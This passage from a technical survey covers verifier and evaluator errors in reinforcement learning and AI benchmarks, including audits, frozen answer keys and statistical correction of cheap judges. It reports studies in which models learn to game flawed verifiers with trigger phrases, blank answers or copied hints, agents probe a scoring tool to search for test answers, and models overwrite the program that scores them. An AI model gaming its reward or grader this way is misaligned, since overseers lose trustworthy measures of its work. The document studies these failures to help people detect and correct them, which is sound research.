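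Adding tests can stop a checker from accepting wrong programs, but it can also make the checker reject correct ones. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes one problem where the new tests caught a wrong program but ran so slowly that most correct programs failed too. On other problems, the new tests used inputs that the specification ruled out. When Rajan had a language model write the repair tests, 61.9% were defective and rejected the reference solution. A developer therefore needs to run known correct programs through a new test suite before training on it.

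Language-model judges mostly err by accepting wrong answers, and some accept answers with no content. Zhao and colleagues gave judges isolated symbols and stock opening phrases in place of answers. Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these on average, and GPT-4o accepted 14.6%. Larger judges did not reliably accept fewer. AceMath-7B-RM, in the table, is an exception to the pattern of accepting too much, so developers can't tell from a verifier's type alone whether it will mostly accept wrong answers or reject right ones.

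#### Proofs of the wrong theorem

Even a proof checker depends on a correct translation of the problem into formal language. Suppose a translator writes a theorem about a whole number n for Lean, a widely used checker, and accidentally requires n to be both even and odd. No such number exists, so the theorem is vacuously true, and a short, valid proof earns full reward without solving the intended problem. A translation error can also make the statement impossible to prove.

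Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman audited five benchmarks of formal mathematics and reported 4,833 findings of both kinds, 398 of which they proved mechanically. Automatic translation is another source of error. Chen and colleagues built a system that translates a model's answer into Lean and then tries to prove it, and 84.5% of the answers it accepted were right. The proofs were sound, so the errors presumably came from the translation.

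Nearly all these rates describe a fixed set of answers, but a model's answers keep changing during training. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, a language-model verifier with no answer key caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. That comparison didn't involve training, but it shows why a J measured before training may not hold during it.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

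The formula for J assumes random errors, and training can still work with a surprising number of them. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, rewarding wrong answers instead of right ones, which reduced J to only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without the flips.

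This result calls for some caution, partly because Qwen models can improve on MATH-500 without any useful reward. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that random rewards noticeably raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score but not Llama3.1-8B's. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model could complete more than half of them, which suggests they were in its training data. Memorization probably doesn't explain everything Lv and colleagues found, because their model learned nothing when they flipped 50% of the rewards and J was zero. But the tolerance for wrong rewards may not carry over to other models. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, although its J was 0.4.

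Random checker errors can affect whole groups of attempts or individual ones. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models on basic Python problems and sometimes reversed the test results for every attempt in a group at once. A reversal turns each advantage into its negative. If it happens with probability p, the average advantage is 1 − 2p times the true one, so the average signal keeps its direction as long as p is below one half. At rates up to 20%, Qwen3 8B ended within one percentage point of the 0.890 it scored without reversals, though the confidence intervals allow larger losses. In a comparison with only a few runs, reversing 10% of individual attempts hurt performance more than reversing 10% of whole groups. Individual reversals scramble the ranking within a group, which GRPO learns from.

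#### The same verifier with different faults

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied verifier errors that depend on what the model writes. They trained models to add and subtract long decimal numbers, because a program can always compute the right answer. They gave the verifier one deliberate fault at a time. The table shows the percentage of right answers on 500 new questions, averaged over 16 attempts at each.

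| Fault in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No fault | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing a polite opening word | 64.3 | 54.3 |
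| Accepts anything containing a certain programming word | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The programming word left both models far worse than before training. At first, an ordinary attempt earned the reward about one time in five, while an attempt with the word always earned it, so training made the word more common. The models began writing code they couldn't run, followed by an invented result, rather than just adding the word to a normal calculation. The polite opening did less harm because a model can open politely and still do the calculation. Once nearly every attempt opened that way, though, they all earned the same reward and the model stopped learning.

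Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a trigger's "conditional advantage", the average advantage that attempts containing the trigger would get from a perfect verifier. They then trained 51 models, each with a different short phrase as the trigger. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. Phrases with a positive one tended to spread and leave the model on a plateau, even when they were rare at first. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage died out before causing harm.

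A verifier's error rate at the start of training is a poor guide to how well the final model performs. Egashira and colleagues compared a verifier that accepted answers slightly too high or slightly too low with one that accepted these errors on only one side. The one-sided verifier had a lower initial false-positive rate but produced a worse final model, probably because its reward pushed every answer in one direction. Another verifier rejected every answer in English, so its false-negative rate began close to 1. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, after which the verifier worked normally and the model learned to do arithmetic.

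Randomness in the reward can also keep a model from learning to exploit the checker. When the programming word worked only half the time, the models didn't take it up and learned almost as well as with a perfect verifier, presumably because correct arithmetic soon brought more reward on average. An instruction-tuned Qwen model didn't learn the exploit either, because it never produced the word and so was never rewarded for it.

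These were artificial faults in a simple task, but models have also found natural ones. Zhao and colleagues trained a model against a judge that tended to accept stock opening phrases as correct answers, and 94% of the model's outputs became one such phrase. When Li, Wu and Liu trained against another judge, 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly into blank answers. Helff and colleagues gave models labelled examples and rewarded them for a rule that reproduced the labels. The verifier was an ordinary deterministic program, but it checked only the labels, and some models learned to list the labels one by one instead of finding a rule.

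Other natural faults do little harm. In a preregistered experiment, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared training on the original tests for a set of Python problems with training on stronger tests. The original tests accepted the same wrong programs every time, which inflated the training reward by about 8 percentage points. Yet the model trained on the stronger tests did only 0.20 points better on new problems (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74), probably because a wrong program that passes one problem's tests doesn't help with the next problem, so the model had no general habit to learn.

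### When reward rises and correctness falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, ask at what point exploitable errors make a model worse. To isolate the effect of false positives, they assume that the verifier accepts every right answer. Let a be the share of all answers that the verifier accepts, which is also the average reward, and let h be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The share of right answers is then a(1 − h). Writing a′ and h′ for the rates at which a and h change during training, correctness falls while reward rises if

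a × h′ > (1 − h) × a′, with a′ above zero.

The left side is the correctness lost because a larger share of the accepted answers are wrong, and the right side is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more answers. Suppose the verifier accepts 60% of a model's answers and 30% of those are wrong, so 42% of all answers are right. After more training it accepts 80%, but half of those are wrong, so only 40% of all answers are right. A developer watching the reward would see a large improvement even though the model has become slightly worse.

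Moya and colleagues also derive when h grows. Sort the answers into right ones (R), false positives (F) and rejected ones (N). For each group, let s be the direction of change in the model's parameters that most quickly raises the logarithm of the group's probability. During training on the verifier's reward, h grows exactly when

(s_F − s_R) · (s_R − s_N) + h|s_F − s_R|² > 0.

The second term, "hack bias", is never negative. False positives contribute to each update in proportion to their share of accepted answers, so the more common they are, the more strongly training reinforces them. The first term, "leakage", can have either sign. It is positive when the changes that favour right answers over rejected ones also favour false positives over right answers, and negative when those changes favour right answers over false positives. If leakage is negative enough, training on the flawed reward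 will reduce h.

Whether correctness improves can depend on how many of the accepted answers are wrong at the start. In a small simulation, correctness and reward rose together when that share was 10%. At 30%, correctness rose for a while and then fell. At 50%, it fell throughout.

Moya and colleagues then tried a real language model, Qwen2-0.5B, which had to replace a string of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that ended in the right two digits but was wrong before them, so copying the hint earned the reward. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained the model on a mixture of 30% right answers, 30% copied hints and 40% answers that the verifier would reject. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% of the answers were right. The experiment shows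 that the failure can happen under ordinary training software, but it is little evidence of how often it happens, because they had built the fault and taught the model to use it.

### Why the training record can't reveal the errors

Moya and colleagues prove that training logs alone can't, in general, reveal whether a verifier accepts wrong answers. Two worlds could have the same prompts, model, verifier and training algorithm, but differ in whether the verifier ever accepts a wrong answer. The algorithm receives only the verdicts, and the same answer gets the same verdict in both worlds, so the record of every answer, verdict, probability and gradient has the same distribution in both. An alarm that used only this record and went off 90% of the time in the world where the verifier accepts wrong answers would go off just as often in the other.

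Knowing that the checker makes errors isn't enough to correct them. For any monitoring program and any accepted answer, there is a world consistent with the record in which the program misjudges that answer at least half the time. No adjustment based only on the record can guarantee fewer false positives without losing right answers. The right answers in one world can be the false positives in another with the same record, and vice versa, so a change that helps in one does harm in the other. A KL penalty has this limitation because it slows movement towards right and wrong answers alike. Majority votes and the model's own confidence have it too, because a program can compute both from the same record.

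These results concern what can be guaranteed when the monitor knows nothing about correctness beyond the verdicts. A person who reads the logs usually knows more. Anyone who saw a model earning full marks for blank answers would realise that something was wrong, because they know that a blank page doesn't solve a mathematics problem. That knowledge comes from outside the training record, as the theorem requires. It isn't enough when the false positives look as plausible as right answers, for instance when a long program fails on one rare input.

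### What audits add

An audit, in this setting, reveals whether an accepted answer is really right. Moya and colleagues use audits to correct each training update in three steps:

1. Find the direction of parameter change that makes the audited wrong answers less likely.
2. Remove the part of that direction that would speed up or slow down the growth of the verifier's reward.
3. Add the remainder to the ordinary update.

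The second step prevents the correction from suppressing right answers along with wrong ones. Accepted answers are either right or false positives, so if the correction leaves their total probability unchanged, any probability it takes from false positives must go to right answers. In a simulation without this step, the correction at first reduced the probability of both.

The guarantee requires a correction strong enough to overcome the push towards false positives from the verifier's reward, and audits that cover every false positive the model produces. If the correction's effect on these errors also stays above some minimum throughout training, the share of false positives among accepted answers has an upper bound that approaches D/(4λκ). Here D is the largest push towards false positives, λ is the strength of the correction and κ measures how effectively it acts on them. The argument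 also depends on the verifier accepting every right answer. If it rejects some, the model could produce fewer false positives and still lose those right answers.

In the digit experiment, auditing every accepted answer raised correctness on new prompts from 2.2% to 97.2%. Auditing a random quarter of them raised it to 95.2%, although the theorem assumes full coverage. This result is encouraging, but all the false positives came from one habit, copying the hint, so a few audits could represent the rest. A verifier with many unrelated faults would probably need more audits, and how few trusted checks can suffice depends on what each one costs.

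### Learning the evaluator's mistakes

Moya and colleagues assume that right answers always earn the reward. The incentives are worse when an evaluator reliably marks a wrong answer as right. Friedl and colleagues, whose theorem about correct feedback appeared in the first section, also prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every sufficiently capable agent will be dishonest on the affected questions. It will predict what the evaluator believes instead of reporting its own best guess.

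An evaluator's mistake is learnable if, given everything the agent can observe, the most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. Suppose the wind gauge from their example is already jammed during training. The agent infers from other measurements an 80% chance of wind, but it is 95% sure the evaluator, who trusts the gauge, will mark "no wind" as correct. Answering "wind" would earn the reward only 5% of the time.

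Random mistakes don't have this effect. If the evaluator knew the weather but reversed its verdict one time in five, the answer "wind" would earn the reward with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. J would be 0.6, and the agent would still do best by giving its honest answer.

The proof is short, since an agent that maximises a reward for agreeing with the evaluator will agree with the evaluator. The result depends mainly on its assumptions. The agent must be "robustly capable", meaning that it chooses the best policy for its reward under every change in its environment that the model allows. Its answers can affect its reward but nothing else in the environment, and the best policy must depend on the circumstances. Under these conditions, an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt implies that, for almost all environments, the agent has an accurate model of how its environment works.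 Friedl and colleagues can therefore say that the agent's answer differs from what it believes and isn't simply an error. No real agent is optimal under every possible change, so their theorem describes the behaviour that the reward encourages but doesn't predict when a particular agent will show it.

The theorem also doesn't cover every faulty verifier. A weak test suite accepts some wrong programs, but it normally also accepts the right one, so a model that can write the right program gains nothing by writing a wrong one. The incentive to cheat appears on tasks too hard for the model to solve honestly. The evidence in Gupta and Joshi's survey fits this. On the hard versions of the logic tasks, one model listed labels instead of finding a rule up to 74% of the time. Wu and Tang, who let models overwrite the program that scored them, found that models learned to cheat most readily when honest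 reward was scarce.

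## Whether the evaluator should stay frozen

If a developer finds errors in a checker and repairs it in the middle of a comparison, some agents will have faced the old checker and others the new one. To prevent this, the method requires an immutable oracle, a term that covers three separate conditions.

If the scoring formula doesn't change, scores stay comparable over time. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI systems on research mathematics, changed its formula in October to include negative scores, so that a system does better by giving no answer than a wrong one. The change makes sense, but nobody can compare a total under the new formula with one from the previous round. First Proof could still report that OpenAI's model solved seven of ten problems, two more than before, because it counted correct answers in both rounds. That comparison is rough, though, because the problems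 were new.

The questions and the answer key must also stay fixed, so that nobody can pick the questions after seeing which agent does well on them. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, make the related complaint that people announce AI's successes on open problems in mathematics but not its failures. Their benchmark fixes 68 open problems of Paul Erdős in advance, gives every system $300 of computing per problem and reports all the results. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems and the other four systems solved none.

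Finally, the agent must not be able to alter the grader, because a score the agent can set itself is not a reliable measure of its work.

No developer has a good reason to relax that last requirement. The debate is about whether people should be able to change the formula and the key.

### Frozen mistakes

An answer key that nobody can change keeps its errors. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) repairs a benchmark of workplace tasks for agents. It corrects the wording or expected result of 56 tasks, 8% of the total, and other repairs to the data and grading bring the affected share to about 14%. The same GPT-4 model scored 49% on the old version and 57% on the new one, so the eight-point difference came from errors in the test.

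Errors in the answer key can also reverse a comparison between models. *Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (2026) had taken the answer to one problem, a speed, from a paper that got it wrong. Two models that gave the wrong speed scored 100%, while twelve that gave the correct one scored 49.82%. If the key had been frozen, those two models would have stayed first on that problem.

FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, needed a much larger repair. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that the June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 of the original 350 and removing 12. A month earlier, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* had reported that an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

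Those errors may have distorted an earlier forecast. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* pooled the results of many models and found that together they had solved 57% of the problems. It estimated that this total would stay below 70% even if all the models were run many more times. If a third of the problems had fatal errors, a perfect mathematician might have scored only about 67%. The match could be a coincidence, because many sound problems were also too hard for the models of the time. Still, when scores level off, it is worth checking the answer key before concluding that the models have reached their limit.

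### How a reused test leaks its answers

A frozen test with a perfect key still wears out, because every score reveals a little about the answers.

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions with a secret key. A developer submits 100 sheets of random answers, and each scores close to 50%. The developer then reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%. The sheets now average about 51.3%. A majority vote of the 100 sheets adds up these small advantages and scores about 60%, although the developer knows nothing about the subject and would score 50% on new questions.

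This is adaptive overfitting, which means using earlier scores on a test to choose later entries to the same test. Few developers would do it so crudely, but one who tries hundreds of prompts against a single leaderboard and keeps whatever raises the score is doing much the same thing.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a leaderboard that reveals less. It works as follows:

1. The organiser computes each new entry's score in private.
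2. If that score beats the best published score by more than a fixed margin, the organiser publishes it, rounded to a multiple of the margin.
3. Otherwise, the organiser repeats the old best score.

With a margin of five percentage points, the leaderboard would normally show the first random sheet's score as 50%. Another sheet would then have to score above 55% to change the leaderboard, and there is only about a 7% chance that any of the other 99 would do so. So the developer usually can't tell which sheets to reverse.

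The method works because the published score can rise at most 20 times with that margin, however many entries arrive, so developers get little feedback to react to. Blum and Hardt prove that, with a suitable margin, the published score stays close to the true performance of the best entry so far. For k entries and n questions, the error is, with high probability, at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). This bound grows very slowly with the number of entries, and it holds even if developers use every published score to design their next entry.

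However, the Ladder does not record a real improvement of two points. It is also unsuitable as a training reward, because a learning algorithm such as GRPO needs a score for every attempt.

#### Agents with a scoring tool

An agent can overfit to a test within a single run if it can check its score as it works. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, gave agents a tool that scored their current answers against the test's own solutions. The agents worked on four scientific tasks, such as estimating galaxy distances from images. In 4,800 runs with two language models, most agents rarely used the tool. Agents called it five or more times in 8% to 22% of runs, depending on the model and task.

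Repeated calls can be honest debugging, so Wiedmann and colleagues looked for signs that agents were searching for the answers. They flagged a run if it made at least five calls and at least half of the repeat calls came after the agent edited files without rerunning any code. 4.4% of runs met both conditions. The share was highest on the galaxy task, at 10% to 15%, and runs there made as many as 111 calls. That task has only 20 images, so each score reveals a lot about the answers.

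Wiedmann and colleagues conclude that these runs barely affected the results, but that is true for only one of the two models. Its main performance measure rose from 0.822 to 0.923 with the tool, or to 0.922 without the flagged runs. The other model rose from 0.865 to 0.889, and leaving out the flagged runs cuts its gain from 0.024 to 0.013. The flag also misses agents that rerun their code between calls while still tuning it to the test. Measuring how much of either gain was real would require testing on new questions.

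### The same code with different verdicts

A grader's verdicts can change even when nobody edits the formula or the key. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, the October 2026 audit mentioned in the first section, examined tau-bench, in which customer-service agents talk to simulated customers and update a database. To score an agent, the reward function resets the database, carries out the correct actions and compares the result with what the agent left behind, but it never restores the agent's version.

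This fault doesn't affect the first verdict, because the function records the agent's version of the database before the reset. But if another program requests a verdict after the session has ended, the function compares the correct database with itself, so an agent that only says goodbye passes the database check.

The auditor's software had requested this later verdict when it scored 4,320 episodes, in which four agents attempted 30 retail tasks under varying conditions. To correct the scores, the auditor replayed each agent's recorded actions on a clean database. All 33,402 tool responses matched the original records, which suggests the replay was faithful.

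| Agent | Original success rate | Corrected success rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% |
| All four | 94.3% | 65.5% |

The fault helped weak performances most, so it distorted the ranking as well as the scores. DeepSeek's model went from a statistical tie for first to 8.8 points behind Qwen3.7-Plus (95% interval 2.0 to 15.6). Tau-bench's own software uses the first verdict, so its scores don't have this error.

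The audit also proposes eight checks for testing a grader like any other program. For example, an agent that did nothing must fail, and scoring an episode must leave its data unchanged. The auditor planted faults in three graders, and the checks caught 54 of the 57 that measurably changed a grader's behaviour. The three they missed were the same fault, planted once in each grader, that hid errors that occurred during scoring.

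### Consistent verdicts that are wrong

An evaluator can also be consistent but often wrong. In November 2026, Im compared several evaluators on 2,160 episodes from tau2-bench, a later version of the benchmark. A small language model that judged each episode twice gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. It agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of episodes, and it passed 92% of the episodes that the benchmark scored as failures.

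To find out which was right, two people labelled 120 episodes without seeing any evaluator's verdict. In 11, the agent had made a database change it should have refused. In 55, it had done everything correctly. The first column of the table is an estimate for all 2,160 episodes.

| Evaluator | Agreement with people on task success | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Correct episodes failed (of 55) |
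|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini as judge | 60% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | 74% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the written policy | 58% | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 77% | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark's own scoring | 82% | 0 | 9 |

The simple rule takes one fact from the answer key, whether a task calls for a change to the database, and checks whether a change happened. It did at least as well as the strongest judge, although it depends on that fact and doesn't check whether the change was the right one.

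The sample has only eleven cases, and Im was one of the two annotators, who both work at the same organisation. But the gaps between the judges are large enough to show that replacing a judge, or adding a document to its prompt, changes the oracle as much as rewriting an answer key. Freezing the small judge would have kept its scores comparable, but the judge would have continued to pass agents that broke the rules.

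### Who gets to correct the key

Freezing an oracle prevents anyone from correcting its errors. If someone is allowed to correct it, other people can try to influence the corrections, and they can succeed even when every ruling is right.

Suppose two equally good agents, A and B, answer 400 questions, and the answer key is wrong on 20 of them. Only A was right on ten of these and only B was right on the other ten, but both agents were marked wrong on all 20. If A's developer appeals the ten that A got right and B's developer appeals none, correct rulings put A 2.5 percentage points ahead. Rescoring both agents with the corrected key doesn't close the gap, because B was wrong on the questions that A's developer appealed.

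A developer that can see the questions has an advantage in such appeals. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, so it could report errors that its rivals couldn't find, whether or not it has done so. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that many of the mathematicians who contributed did not know the details of this arrangement.

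An appeal process should therefore be independent of the agents and their developers. Reviewers can examine every question, or a random sample, so that corrections don't depend on who complains. Epoch's 2026 review came close to this: AI checked the whole benchmark for errors, and people reviewed the results before Epoch published new scores. Reviewers also shouldn't know which agent a ruling would help. First Proof's thirty expert graders, for example, saw only anonymised solutions. Such a process works best for plain mistakes, which are easier to settle than disputes over what an ambiguous market question meant.

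Agents' answers can still help reviewers decide what to recheck. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests language models on statistics exams, rechecked every multiple-choice question that at most one model had got right. The original exam materials confirmed two errors in the key. Using models' answers to select questions and other evidence to settle them seems sensible. But this method misses errors in the key that two or more models share. It would have missed the wrong speed in the mathematical modelling benchmark, which two models had matched.

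### Hiding the questions

Keeping questions secret makes it harder for agents to learn the answers in training, and Epoch has published only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 remaining problems. But secrecy doesn't stop information from leaking through repeated scoring, and it keeps outsiders from finding mistakes in the hidden problems. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* points out that the first public example problem made no sense as written, and that apparently nobody had reported this before. The problem's author agreed, and Epoch corrected the text.

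First Proof uses new questions in each round, which makes comparisons between rounds less exact. The Erdős benchmark starts with public problems that nobody has solved, so no answers can leak until somebody solves one. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, Epoch AI plans to drop any problem solved before a model's training data ends and to compare all models on the rest. This is fair to every model, but the test will shrink as more problems are solved.

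### Versions and rescoring

After a correction, the benchmark needs a new version number, and anyone publishing a score should state which version they used. *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests language models on Australian clinical policy, had six releases between July and October 2026. Two of them changed how some questions were scored, so the paper warns against comparing scores across those changes. Two later releases only added models, so the existing scores remained comparable.

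*A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems* (Arora, Avaiya and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that attaches a fingerprint to each result, computed from the model, the data, the scoring methods and the settings. If two results have different fingerprints, they may not be comparable. Matching fingerprints don't guarantee identical results, however. In the tau-bench fault, the same code and settings gave different verdicts depending on when a program requested them.

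*Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) explains that a benchmark's maintainers can rescore the stored answers if only the key or the grader was wrong. If the question itself changes, the agents need to answer it again.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records one repair of each type in January 2026. Epoch regraded the stored answers after finding a fault in the grader, and found that five GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 configurations had solved the problem. After finding a fault in a problem statement, it reran only the models that had scored above 10%, and two solved the corrected problem. Limiting the rerun saved money and probably changed little, because weaker models were unlikely to succeed. But each problem was worth about two points on this 48-problem test, so a model just below the cutoff could have missed a noticeable gain.

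Deleting faulty questions takes less work than repairing them, but it can change the ranking. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) describes a study of twelve multiple-choice benchmarks by Balepur and colleagues, in which removing badly written questions changed the ranking of models more than removing questions at random. The remaining questions may differ in subject or difficulty, so the new ranking may not be better. AI can't yet repair questions reliably. When three models revised a set of flawed questions, the share with at least two detected flaws fell from 97% to only between 64% and 68%.

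Rescoring agents with a corrected answer key can fix their ranking, but it doesn't change what they learned from rewards based on the wrong key. To undo that training, a developer would have to go back to a copy of the agent saved before the error did much harm and retrain it with the corrected key.

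## When the truth is expensive to obtain

When answers are expensive to check, a developer may check too few to tell two agents apart, even with a perfect answer key. Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time and a developer checks 400 of its answers. The measured score has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/400), or 2 percentage points, so the agent will often score as low as 78% or as high as 82%.

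Comparing two agents is harder, because luck affects both scores. If each agent answers a different 400 questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 2.8 points. To detect a real gap of two points with the reliability that Foresight Arena targets, the developer would have to check about 5,000 answers from each agent. Giving both agents the same questions helps, since a question that both get right or both get wrong doesn't affect the difference. If their results differ on 10% of the questions, about 1,550 questions are enough. Detecting a gap of one point takes four times as many in either case.

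### What a check costs

An answer key costs money once and can then be used to score any number of agents. Open-ended work has no key, so experts have to read every new agent's answers. *EuroExec* (2026), which tests language models on business decisions, explains that a different group of evaluators would produce different numbers. Once the organisation loses access to the original experts, adding newer models also becomes infeasible without repeating the whole study. *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges* notes that clinical text is also expensive for experts to label.

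A language model's opinion costs far less. *JudgeLM* (2023) reports spending about $4,000 on 100,000 judgements by GPT-4, or four cents each.

Training makes the difference much larger. Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic with faulty verifiers, using 256 attempts per step for 500 steps, or 128,000 attempts per run. At four cents each, a language model could judge that many for about $5,000. An expert spending ten minutes on each would need more than 21,000 hours, or over ten years of full-time work. A program can check sums for almost nothing, but it can't check whether a treatment plan is sound. A laboratory test also requires materials and equipment, and a clinical trial requires patients.

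### Correcting a cheap judge with a few true labels

Replacing the experts with a cheap judge can put agents in the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Agent A gets those 80 right and 5 more, and agent B gets those 80 right and 15 more. If the judge's answers serve as the key, A matches it on 95 questions and B on only 85, because an agent is marked wrong whenever it is right and the judge is wrong. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that this reversal always happens on yes-or-no questions when every agent is right wherever the judge is. They also tested Llama-3-70B as a judge. It was right on 79% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but using its answers as the key put the ten best models badly out of order.

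A better approach is to have the judge mark everything and experts mark a random sample. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to combine the two. Count each verdict as 1 for "right" and 0 for "wrong", and do the same for the truth. With n checked answers and N unchecked ones, the estimate of the agent's accuracy is

average verdict on the N unchecked answers − average of (verdict − truth) on the n checked answers.

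The second average measures how much too generous the judge is. The variance of the estimate is

Var(verdict)/N + Var(verdict − truth)/n.

However bad the judge is, the estimate is correct on average if the checked answers are a random sample from the same pool as the unchecked ones and the judge has not learned from the checked answers. A judge that had learned from them would look more accurate on them than it is on the unchecked ones.

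A judge that accepts 96% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones will pass 82.8% of the answers from an agent that is right 80% of the time. If experts check 400 of those answers, they might find that the judge accepted 24 wrong ones and rejected 13 right ones, so its pass rate is too high by 11/400, or 2.75 points. If the judge passes 82.8% of another 20,000 answers, subtracting 2.75 points gives a corrected estimate of about 80%. Its standard error is 1.53 points, compared with 2 points using only the 400 expert labels. Experts would have to check about 680 answers to get the same precision without the judge.

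Most of the remaining error comes from the 400 labels. Running the judge on a million answers instead of 20,000 would lower the standard error only to 1.51 points.

#### The most that a judge can add

The method can also make the estimate less precise. If a judge passed 80% of answers at random, correcting for its mistakes would add noise, and the 400 labels would give only about as much precision as 200 labels used without the judge. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by weighting the judge's contribution. It estimates the weight from the data, and a useless judge gets a weight near zero.

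With the best weight and unlimited verdicts, n labels give the same precision as n/(1 − ρ²) labels used without the judge, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. In the example ρ is 0.7, so 400 labels are equivalent to at most 784, and the standard error can't fall below 1.4 points. The limit would be 533 labels with a correlation of 0.5, and about 2,100 with a correlation of 0.9.

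The judge in this example is worth no more than a doubling, even though it agrees with the truth on 90.8% of answers. The agent is right on 80% of answers, so a judge that accepted all of them would agree with the truth 80% of the time while providing no information.

### Judges that are no better than the agent

Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can get a more precise estimate from the same labels and verdicts. They also prove that the gain is at most a factor of two when the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time but no more often than the agent is right. Developers of the newest models are often in this position, because their model may be better than anything available to judge it.

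If a judge makes at least as many mistakes as the agent it judges, at most half of its rejections are correct. Both totals include the wrong answers that the judge accepts. The agent's other mistakes are the wrong answers that the judge rejects, and the judge's other mistakes are the right answers that it rejects. The judge must therefore reject at least as many right answers as wrong ones.

Let u be the share of rejected answers that are really wrong, v the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects, e the agent's error rate and r the judge's rejection rate. From the definition of correlation,

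ρ² = (u − e)/(1 − e) × (v − r)/(1 − r).

If the judge's verdicts are at all informative in the right direction, both fractions are positive. The first is at most u, which is at most one half, and the second is at most 1. So ρ² is at most one half, and 1/(1 − ρ²) is at most two.

If the agent is better and gets 95% of answers right, the judge from the example, with the same error rates, agrees with the truth on 94.7% of answers, a higher share than before. But because so few answers are now wrong, slightly more than half of the judge's rejections are mistakes. Combined with the judge's verdicts, 400 true labels now give at most the precision of 576 labels, down from 784.

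In experiments on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of chat responses, the largest possible gain stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Letting the judge report a probability instead of a plain verdict helped somewhat, but the gain was still below two when the agent was better than the judge.

#### Ways around the limit

The theorem assumes that judging an answer is about as hard as producing one, but a small program can check a formal proof even if finding it took years. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the agent, each label could in principle be worth four labels without the judge. The theorem also assumes that experts check a random sample of answers. Sampling separately from different groups of questions might do somewhat better, but Dorner and colleagues found that even then, adding a judge rarely more than doubled the value of the labels for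 the strongest models.

Later work has refined the statistics without overturning the limit. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) identifies combinations of judge accuracy and agent accuracy for which a corrected judge gives more precise results than human labels alone. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate. A developer who already knows roughly what those rates are has information that the theorem doesn't assume. But the rates have to hold for the new agent, and a judge might be more lenient with one agent than with another.

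A common way to correct a judge's pass rate is to subtract its false-positive rate and divide by J, the gap between its acceptance rates for right and wrong answers. In the example this gives (0.828 − 0.30)/0.66, or 80%. The correction is risky with a weak judge because J is small. If J were 0.1, an error of one point in the pass rate would become an error of ten points in the result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) found this correction unstable for weak judges on law questions, while the weighted method from *PPI++* worked relatively well. In some comparisons the uncorrected verdicts gave about the right difference between two models, but only because the judge was wrong by similar amounts about both.

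Adding judges helps less than one might hope. According to Gupta and Joshi, Kohli found that nine leading judges carried only about as much information as two independent ones, because they tended to make the same mistakes. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) adds that working out how to combine a larger panel's verdicts uses up more of the scarce true labels.

### Designing RNA for one predictor

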